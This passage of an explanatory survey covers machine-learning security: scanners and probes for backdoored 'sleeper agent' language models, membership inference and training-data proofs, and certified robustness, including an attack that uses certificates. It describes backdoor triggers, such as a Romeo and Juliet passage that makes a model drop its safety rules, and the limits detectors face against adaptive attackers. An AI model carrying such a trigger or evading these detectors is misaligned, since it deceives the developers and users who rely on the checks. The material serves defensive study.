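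The scanner raised no false alarms among 13 models, but with so few models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 clean prompts. Even a rate of 1% would matter on a large public site. If 10 models out of 10,000 had backdoors, the scanner would catch about nine and also flag about 100 sound ones. AI News, a trade publication, notes that the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option for a flagged one is to discard it.

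The scanner has no formal guarantee, and it may miss triggers that vary or backdoors that an attacker has trained to ignore near matches to the trigger. The result of 36 out of 41 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker, who would plant a backdoor that the scanner detects poorly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which looks for one internal mechanism common to many backdoors, also reports that changing triggers and those based on features of the text remain hard to detect.

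A detector can be useful without finding the exact trigger. For the model that responds to DEPLOYMENT, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a group of similar prompts highest, such as "you are now deployed", though none of them set off the backdoor. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from the apothecary's scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. For that model, the method found prompts about playing an archaic character, which also failed to set off the backdoor. An investigator who saw these prompts would know roughly where to look, while someone who only counted bad outputs would have recorded both models as clean.

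Other researchers ignore the trigger and train a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, such probes ranked a case of imminent misbehaviour above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples contained no hint of the trigger. A company could run a probe like this while customers use the model, without first searching 69 billion strings. But the tested models had planted backdoors, and a model that learned to deceive by itself might not produce the same internal signal.

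## Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The term had no older meaning in computer security. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) popularized it, and the researchers took the problem from earlier work on the privacy of statistics. The definition has hardly changed since then, but the purpose has. Shokri and colleagues wanted to measure how much a model reveals about patients or customers, and other researchers have since proposed using the same test to prove that a company trained a model on someone's work.

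### Averages that identify people

Suppose a firm's database will report total salaries but never one person's salary. A user can still find an employee's salary by requesting the total for all staff and the total for everyone except that employee, then subtracting. Statisticians call preventing such disclosures statistical disclosure control. One ideal in that field, the Dalenius desideratum, is that a published result should reveal nothing about a person that people couldn't have known without it.

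Any useful model reveals something about people whose data it was not trained on. If a model shows that people with some visible trait often carry a gene for a disease, anyone who meets a stranger with the trait can guess that the stranger carries the gene, even if the stranger's data was never used to train it. Shokri and colleagues therefore ask only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

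Nils Homer and colleagues had answered a version of this question for genetics in 2008. A medical study might publish only how common each genetic variant was among its participants. Someone who has a person's genome can compare it with those frequencies and with those in the general population. If, across thousands of positions, the study's frequencies are slightly closer to the person's genome than the general population's are, the person was probably a participant. If every participant had the same disease, the person probably has it too. Researchers called these "tracing" attacks.

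Shokri and colleagues describe their problem as "essentially the same" as inferring membership from a table, except that the attacker queries a model instead. They used Google's and Amazon's commercial services to train models on 10,000 shopping records each. Their attack determined whether a record was in the training data with a median accuracy of 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

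### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game, in the style of cryptography:

1. A challenger draws a training set $D$ from some source and trains a model $f$ on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from $D$, and on tails, a fresh record from the same source that is not in $D$.
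3. The attacker receives the record, and may query the model and draw other records from the source.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

Both kinds of record come from the same source, so the attacker can beat a coin toss only by learning something from the model.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on an example. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below some threshold. Against a model that Carlini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It did much better on the 1% with the highest loss, which were all non-members, but that would be of little use to someone trying to identify the participants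 in a medical study.

Average accuracy can also make a dangerous attack look harmless. Suppose one attack infers membership with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, even though the first violates the privacy of one person in a thousand and the second is useless.

For this reason Carlini and colleagues report the true positive rate, the share of members that an attack flags, at a low false positive rate such as 0.1%. They also built an attack that does well by this measure. It relies on "shadow models", which the attacker trains to imitate the target, half of them with the record $x$ in their training data and half without. The attacker records how confident each shadow model is about $x$, and fits one bell curve to the scores from the first half and another to those from the second.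 The attacker then asks how well each curve explains the target model's score $s$:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid x\text{ in the training data})}{p(s\mid x\text{ not in the training data})}.$$

Suppose the shadow models' scores on a certain photograph are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for models trained without it, a mean of 4 for models trained with it, and a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. If the target model scores 5, the likelihood ratio is $e^{-1/2}/e^{-9/2}=e^4$, so the score is about 55 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. Another photograph might be so easy that every model scores 5 on it, and the ratio would then be 1. An attack that uses only the target model's loss would give the same result for both photographs. If the two distributions are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test of the score catches more members than a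 threshold on this ratio at the same false positive rate.

The comparison below is for CIFAR-10. It includes an attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
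| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest average accuracy of the four, but it identifies seven times as many members as the attack by Shokri and colleagues.

### How often a flagged record is a member

Someone who runs the test on a single record wants to know how likely a flagged record is to be a member. That also depends on how common members are among the records tested. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, and the attack has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the probability is

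$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The probability that a flagged record is a member depends on the share of members among the candidates, even when the attack and the model stay the same. For example, an attack might have a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 1 in 100 of 10,000 candidates is a member, the attack flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged record has a 9% probability of being a member. If half the candidates are members, it flags 500 members and 50 non-members, and the probability is 91%.

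Half the records in the membership game are members, but the share is far smaller in most real uses. A hospital's training set, for example, holds only a few of the people an attacker might ask about. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack with members making up at most 10% of candidates. They also made the attacker choose the threshold from shadow models alone, because a real attacker can't tune it on the target's own training data. The probability that a flagged record was a member often fell from near certainty to a much lower value, especially when the developer had used standard techniques to prevent overfitting.

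### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs, is close to being a statement about membership. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

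Let $D$ be the dataset with the record in question and $D'$ the one without it, and let $S$ be the set of models for which an attacker answers "member". The probability on the left is the attack's true positive rate for that record, and the one on the right is its false positive rate. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of members. This limit is guaranteed, so it also holds against future attacks.

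The protection that differential privacy gives against membership inference depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=8$, the guarantee still allows an attacker a true positive rate of over 99.9% at a 1% false positive rate. A company that calls its model "differentially private" without giving $\varepsilon$ has therefore promised very little. Jebreel and Sánchez treat values up to 1 as meaningful, and note that differential privacy slows training and makes models less accurate, which discourages companies from using it.

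Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time, so if a dataset contains ten copies of an article, the limit for all ten together is $10\varepsilon$. The guarantee also doesn't stop anyone from using a model's general findings to guess the genes of someone who isn't in the dataset.

Membership inference can show that a claim of differential privacy is false, but a failed attack doesn't confirm the claim. If an attack reliably identifies 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 (again ignoring $\delta$). A company that claimed $\varepsilon=1$ must then have a mistake in its proof or its code.

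### From measuring a leak to proving a use

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) calls the newer use a "training data proof". In this use, an author or publisher wants to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on a particular work. The question matters in lawsuits such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI* and *New York Times v. OpenAI*.

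Membership inference uses the same mathematics in privacy tests and training data proofs, but almost everything else differs. In a privacy test, a researcher attacks a model whose training data they already know, and a successful attack is bad for the people in the data. In a training data proof, the people whose work may be in the data run the attack and want it to succeed. A false positive makes a privacy measurement slightly less accurate, but in court it would mean accusing a company of something it didn't do.

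Zhang and colleagues argue that using membership inference to prove a model was trained on a particular work is statistically unsound, because nobody can work out the test's false positive rate. This is the chance that the test would flag the work if the developer had trained the same model without it. A researcher with a small model can estimate the rate by training the model many times without the work and counting the false alarms. But an author suing the maker of ChatGPT doesn't know the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

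The usual substitute is to run the test on other works that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose that half of the models trained without the disputed article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will never flag the other articles, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, even though it is 50% for the disputed article.

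### Datasets that give the answer away

Newer articles also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found this problem in eight published datasets for testing membership inference. Their simple classifiers, which had no access to the target model, did better than the best reported attacks on all eight.

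In one dataset, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. Without access to a model, a program that looked for the latest date in each text caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%. The best attack with access to a model caught 43.2%.

Other researchers had tried to avoid this in a dataset of Project Gutenberg books by using only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so that members and non-members would be equally old. But the classifier picked up other differences, such as the site's new format for the notice at the front of its files and links that now ended in ".html" instead of ".htm".

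Some results below use the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack on a model | Classifier without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
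| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |

The last margin is tiny, but even a tie would be damaging, because a classifier that ignores the model can only guess in a fair version of the membership game. Das and colleagues show that we can't determine from these datasets whether the published attacks learned anything from the models.

One response is to compare works published just before and just after the date when data collection ended. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can help only with works published near that date. A developer may also have copied a particular website a year earlier. In that case, none of the site's "before" articles are members, even if the model learned from its older ones.

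Another proposed test compares the probability a model assigns to a published work with the probability it assigns to the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random, and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every extract from the books before training a model. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained the model on the books.

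### Near-copies

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine how a defendant might challenge evidence from a membership inference attack. An auditor shows the judge a list of images that the attack flagged as training data, along with the attack's low false positive rate. The defendant then collects similar images that were certainly not in the training data and asks the judge to run the attack on those.

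In experiments with image classifiers, the attacks often flagged these lookalikes too. Against one CIFAR-10 model, the likelihood-ratio attack's false positive rate was 32 times higher on lookalikes than on the auditor's data, and another attack's was over 1,800 times higher. The second attack still flagged only around 5% of lookalikes, because its rate on the auditor's data was about 0.003%, but a judge would have been told the 0.003% figure.

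Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant ethnic group, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than others. They also cite studies of firearm matching, in which examiners' false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when the right gun was no longer guaranteed to be among the candidates.

Text on the web often has near-copies because newspapers reprint agency stories and other sites mirror whole pages. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model further on news articles, then tested membership inference on articles that were absent from this data but had near-copies in it. A likelihood-ratio attack with a nominal false positive rate of 1% wrongly flagged 99.7% of them as members. It flagged absent articles without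 near-copies at roughly the expected rate.

If one absent article in ten has a near-copy in the training data, the overall false positive rate is

$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 99.7\%\approx 10.9\%,$$

about eleven times the rate the auditor would quote. Removing near-copies before training didn't solve the problem, because articles just different enough to escape the filter still caused false alarms more than 90% of the time. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original did so only 10% of the time, at a nominal rate of 5%, so the attack was mostly reacting to shared wording.

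This matters less if the plaintiff only wants to show that the model learned from some version of an article, which the attack detected very well. It matters a great deal if the developer had a licence for one newspaper's reprint and a different newspaper is suing. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors say whether they are claiming that the model learned from the exact text or from some version of it, and give no verdict on the exact text when they can't rule out near-copies.

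### Canaries, watermarks and extracted text

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first requires the author to plant evidence before publishing. A news site could choose one of 1,000 random strings, called a canary, and hide it in a page's code where only a web crawler will read it. Later the site measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model never saw the canary, the published string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the test succeeds whenever the canary ranks among the best $k$ of $N$ strings,

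$$\text{false positive rate}\le \frac{k}{N}.$$

This holds for any model because the randomness comes from the author's choice of string, not from the training. Fans and reviewers also won't quote a random string, so it avoids the Harry Potter problem. But it can't help authors who have already published their work without one, and the site needs some way to measure the model's loss.

The second method uses watermarks. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the author's text using green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text also uses green words more often. According to Zhang and colleagues, a statistical test can detect this with few false positives even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. For a large model, though, 5% is far more text than almost any single author or publisher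 could supply.

The third is to get the model to reproduce the work, as plaintiffs in several lawsuits have tried to do. If a short prompt produces several sentences of an article word for word, coincidence is very unlikely, because so many other continuations were possible. A summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned enough to do that from Wikipedia. Even a long quotation doesn't show which copy of the text the developer used.

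### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

Critics of membership inference on language models had mostly tested weak attacks, since strong ones require training many models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models in the usual way, on each text once. It reached about 0.8 for a model trained on its data ten times.

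For one of these models, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack was most confident about were members. Half of all the candidates were members. If only 1 in 100 had been, a text flagged at the same threshold would have had about a 2.4% chance of being a member.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave an attacker an advantage that no real attacker has. They repeated the final part of the original training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's data and methods. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. For comparison, they used the institute's own model, which had seen the same data without the inserted documents.

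For documents that the model had seen only once, comparing it with its twin gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 3.8% of members. The probability that a flagged document was a member was 0.8% if 1 in 500 candidates were members, 17% if 1 in 20 were, and 79% if half were. A refined score raised the share of members caught to 8.8%. The attack caught far more of the papers that the model had seen eight times, about 79%, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

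Attacks without a second model for comparison did much worse, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57. Banaei and colleagues quote a score of 0.66 for one of these attacks on *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark whose members and non-members match in quality, date and vocabulary. On their own pairs, which also matched in difficulty, the same attack scored 0.53. The two tests used different models, but the lower score suggests that such attacks partly detect how predictable a text is.

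Groups of documents were much easier to identify. With only 13 matched pairs, a statistical test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been in the training data. To run the same test, a publisher would need comparable articles that the model had not seen. Without them, the effect of training on similar texts can be larger than the effect the test is meant to detect. The inserted documents included many scientific papers, and the model also became better at predicting papers it had never seen. That improvement was almost twice as large as the additional improvement on papers it had seen.

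A publisher could meet the requirement by writing articles in matched pairs and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to release. However, this method uses real articles as canaries, and it also requires planning ahead.

The experiment does weaken Zhang and colleagues' claim that it is impossible to find out how a model would have behaved without a work in its training data. For OLMo, an outsider can come close to finding out. When Banaei and colleagues replaced the twin with a model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, the attack kept 92% of its advantage over guessing. The objection still holds for closed commercial models, whose training data outsiders don't have. If a court ordered the company to hand over that data, the publisher could search it instead of using the attack.

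### When the attack fails

Companies can also misread the test the opposite way, by treating a failed attack as evidence that a model is private. This matters outside research because the European Data Protection Board counts resistance to such attacks towards a finding that a model is anonymous. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage, because attacks that recover whole records reveal even more. If nobody could tell whether a record was in the training data, those stronger attacks would fail too, but a failed test shows only that one attacker, using one method, could not tell.

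Anyone who ran only the loss-based attack on the CIFAR-10 model would have found no leak at a 0.1% false positive rate, although the likelihood-ratio attack revealed one. Carlini and colleagues warned that some training methods might be considered private only because they had resisted weak attacks.

Similar caution applies to language models. In the OLMo experiment, attacks that used only the finished model did little better than guessing, yet in 85% of pairs the document in the training data had gained more than its partner. An overall average can also hide which people are most at risk. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack that used the twin identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

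Failing to extract a text is even weaker evidence that it was absent from the training data. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 members but couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. They estimated that even the easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Jebreel and Sánchez think the danger has been overstated, because ordinary measures against overfitting weaken the likelihood-ratio attack and can also make the model more accurate. Developers therefore have good reason to use these measures, but they come without a proof of privacy. Developers also can't simply find and delete the vulnerable records, because the attack at its strictest settings flagged largely different records when Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the training with different random choices.

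## Certified robustness

A classifier's robustness is certified if someone has proved that changing an input by less than a stated amount will not alter the classifier's answer. Red teaming, jailbreak tests and membership inference attacks can find weaknesses but cannot prove that none exist, whereas this proof covers every attack within the stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. The word "certified" can mislead, because elsewhere in the security industry it usually means that an authority has examined a product and approved it.

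### Inspectors and proofs

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging the security of computer systems. Government evaluators examined each product and rated it on a scale from D, the lowest grade, to A1. Multics, the operating system in which Karger and Schell had hidden their trap doors, received a B2 rating in 1985.

The Common Criteria, an international standard, later replaced the Orange Book. The manufacturer writes down what its product protects and against which threats, and a licensed laboratory checks the product against that document. A national authority then reviews that work and issues a certificate for one version of the product in a stated configuration. How strict the certification is depends on the document. Windows 2000, for example, earned a certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed its users were not hostile.

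In mathematics, a certificate is something that lets anyone check a claim without repeating the work behind it. Suppose a baker has 10 cups of flour and 8 of sugar. A cake takes two cups of flour and one of sugar, and a tray of biscuits takes one of flour and two of sugar. If the baker makes $x$ cakes and $y$ trays, then

$$2x+y\le 10,\qquad x+2y\le 8.$$

Adding these and dividing by three gives $x+y\le 6$, so the baker can make at most six things in all. This short calculation is a certificate, which anyone can check without trying every combination of cakes and biscuits or trusting an inspector.

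The highest grades of both the Orange Book and the Common Criteria require mathematical proofs about a product's design, so a security certificate can involve proof, as a robustness certificate in machine learning does. Even then, an authority decides whether the proofs are good enough.

### Adversarial examples and distance

In a well-known example, a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. Similarly, people hear one altered recording as "What is the time?", but a speech recogniser transcribes it as "Cancel my meeting".

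Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person", so researchers usually limit the attacker by distance instead. A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values, which researchers often scale to lie between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is the list of changes the attacker makes to them, there are three common ways to measure its size:

- The $\ell_0$ size is the number of values that change. A sticker on a road sign is small by this measure, even if it changes those values a lot.
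- The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any one value. A slight change in the lighting is small by this measure, although it affects the whole image.
- The $\ell_2$ size is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.

A classifier $F$ is robust at an input $x$, up to a distance $\epsilon$, if

$$\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;F(x')=F(x)\quad\text{for every }x'.$$

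Deciding exactly whether a prediction is robust is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method is always fast. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) mention leading methods that needed up to five minutes per image on a small network and still finished only about 80% of the images. Most certifiers therefore either prove that the prediction is robust or give up, and giving up does not mean that an adversarial example exists.

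### What the founding papers meant

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. It misread 4.2% of ordinary test images. One attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.1, raised the error to about 15%. Their certificate proved that no attack within that limit could raise it above 35%. The worst-case error is therefore between about 15% and 35%.

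This certificate is an upper bound on the network's error, and a high bound may reflect the method of calculation more than the network. A rival method could prove only that the same network's error would stay below 99%. The rival researchers' method gave a bound of 26% for a network they had trained themselves, while Raghunathan and colleagues' method gave 93% for that network.

Raghunathan and colleagues also noted that "certificate" already had a meaning in convex optimisation, where it proves that a solution is close to the best possible, and said they meant something different. They compared their work with formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of programs. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) described certified defences as "provably robust against all attackers in some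 family". The guarantee covers only attackers in that family, so a reader who overlooks the qualifier will greatly overestimate it.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used "certification" for a check that a program runs on a single prediction. The program issues a certificate stating the largest attack the prediction can withstand, though their word for this, "award", suggests an authority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, contrasted certified defences with "empirical" ones, which only seem to resist known attacks.

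These researchers all meant a proof, and none defined the word in terms of an approving body. The meaning had changed slightly between optimisation, where a certificate concerns a solution, and machine learning, where it concerns a prediction. The resemblance to product certification is a coincidence, as with the two kinds of kernel in the first section. This coincidence is riskier, though, because both kinds of certificate concern security and a buyer could easily come across both, especially now that European law provides for certification schemes. A buyer who reads that a model is "certified robust" may ask which body certified it, when the useful questions are what distance the proof covers and for what share of inputs it holds.

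According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers use "certified defence" to mean a way of training a model, a measurement on test data before release, or a check on each prediction after release. Some certified training methods only use rules of thumb that make a later proof easier, so a model trained this way may have no certificate.

### Randomized smoothing

Lecuyer and colleagues based their defence on differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can affect the output of a computation. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and so limited how much a change to the pixels can affect the prediction. Cohen and colleagues found a better bound for this kind of defence, which they called randomized smoothing.

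It starts with any classifier $f$. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and has $f$ classify them all. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier $g$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each brightness value. If $f$ gives the most common answer, A, with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then $g$ will keep answering A for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

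$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.326.

With only two classes, A and B, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image $x$. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud to $x+\delta$ without changing its shape.
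2. The defender knows only that $f$ answers A on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. To be safe, the defender assumes that $f$ does so in whichever places leave A with the smallest share of the moved cloud.
3. Those are the places that are most likely in the original cloud compared with the moved one. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the last section, the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with A on the near side and B on the far side.
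4. For a share $p_A$ of the original cloud to lie on A's side, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$.
5. The attacker has moved the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. A's share of the moved cloud is therefore $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
6. A remains the most common answer as long as its share is above one half, which means as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

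The proof does not depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks far too large for the exact methods. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger distance. The guarantee covers only $g$, so a company that certified $g$ but sold the faster $f$ would be selling a model without a guarantee.

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is

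$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx 1.16.$$

In practice, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their estimate was cautious enough that each radius had at most a 0.1% chance of being too large. A service that certified a million images this way could expect up to 1,000 false certificates.

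The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the cautious estimate of $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100000}$, or about 0.99993. With $\sigma=0.5$, the largest possible radius for any image is therefore about 1.9. Adding more noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and can also certify at a given radius. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported:

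| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certified accuracy comes from a test on 500 images, so its margin of error is up to about four percentage points. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

### How far 1.16 goes

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by

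$$\frac{1.163}{\sqrt{150528}}\approx 0.0030,$$

which is about 0.76 of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole levels. Making every value one level brighter is a change of 1.52, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although nobody would see the difference. It does cover a change of one level to nearly 88,000 of the values, or of 29 levels to 100 of them.

Shifting an image by one pixel can move it far outside the certified radius. If the left half is black and the right half white, a sideways shift turns a column of 224 pixels from black to white or the reverse. Each pixel has three values, so the distance between the original and shifted images is $\sqrt{672}$, or about 25.9, which is 22 times the certified radius. Rotating a detailed photograph slightly also changes many values at once. The classifier may well handle such changes correctly, but this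 certificate doesn't prove that it will.

### Certified and wrong

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Feffer and colleagues considered the same charge against red teaming. Cullen and colleagues' first theorem is that incorrect predictions can have certificates, just as correct ones can. They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has already attacked the input.

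Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a stop sign by a distance of 3, and the smoothed classifier labels the result a speed-limit sign with a certified radius of 1.16. The certificate is valid. It proves that no further change smaller than 1.16, even one meant to correct the error, will alter the label.

Cullen and colleagues also imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer with a probability of 0.75. With $\sigma=0.5$, this useless classifier would have a radius of about 0.34 on every image. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so the classifier would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. But calculating certified accuracy requires the right answers, and a customer with one new photograph has only the prediction and its radius.

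Mangal and colleagues prove that an input which passes the check is not an adversarial example. This seems to contradict the stop sign example, but they assume the attacker cannot change an input by more than the certified distance. If the attacker with the stop sign had stayed within that limit, the original photograph would lie inside the certified region around the altered one, and both would have the same label. The attacker exceeded it, so the theorem doesn't apply.

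Both results are correct, but Cullen and colleagues' conclusion is slightly too strong. A certificate does rule out the possibility that a change smaller than its radius has already altered the answer, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. This is of little use to users, because they can't force an attacker to stay within the radius. Neither theorem helps if the classifier was wrong about the original photograph.

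Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect people who read "guaranteed" to neglect other defences. They also respond to the objection that certificates are still a research tool for experts, arguing that less technical readers will meet the claims as the tools spread. This is plausible, but they didn't survey any users, so the paper can't show how many people make the mistake.

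### How certificates can help an attacker

An attacker who can see an image's certificate knows that no change smaller than the certified radius will alter the label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this to build an attack in *Et Tu Certifications*. If an image has a certified radius of 1.16, the attacker can jump just beyond that distance, then use the new point's certificate to decide how far to jump next. Once the attacker reaches an image with a different label, every image within that image's certified radius also has the new label, so the attacker can safely move back towards the original within that radius and make the change smaller.

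The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the altered image had its own certificate, since a system might reject images without one. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma=0.5$, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median change of 0.83. A standard attack that did not use the certificates succeeded on 92%, with a median of 0.92, and took about four times as long. On ImageNet the medians were further apart, at 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for the standard one. The medians include only successful attacks, so part of the difference may come from the new attack failing on harder images.

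For most of the CIFAR-10 images, the researchers found an altered version with a different label and a valid certificate. This shows that the case in the position paper's theorem is common. The altered images did not break any certificates, because each one lay outside the certified region of its original.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. A company would also have to hide the class probabilities, since anyone who has those and the noise level can calculate the radius. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the mathematical sense of a certificate, which is useful because other people can check it, or with Kerckhoffs's advice to rely only on a small secret that is easy to replace. The attacker in these experiments already had detailed access to the model and could probably have calculated the certificates anyway. Secrecy would protect better against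 an outsider, who would first have to build an imitation of the model.

### Rounding errors and a bug

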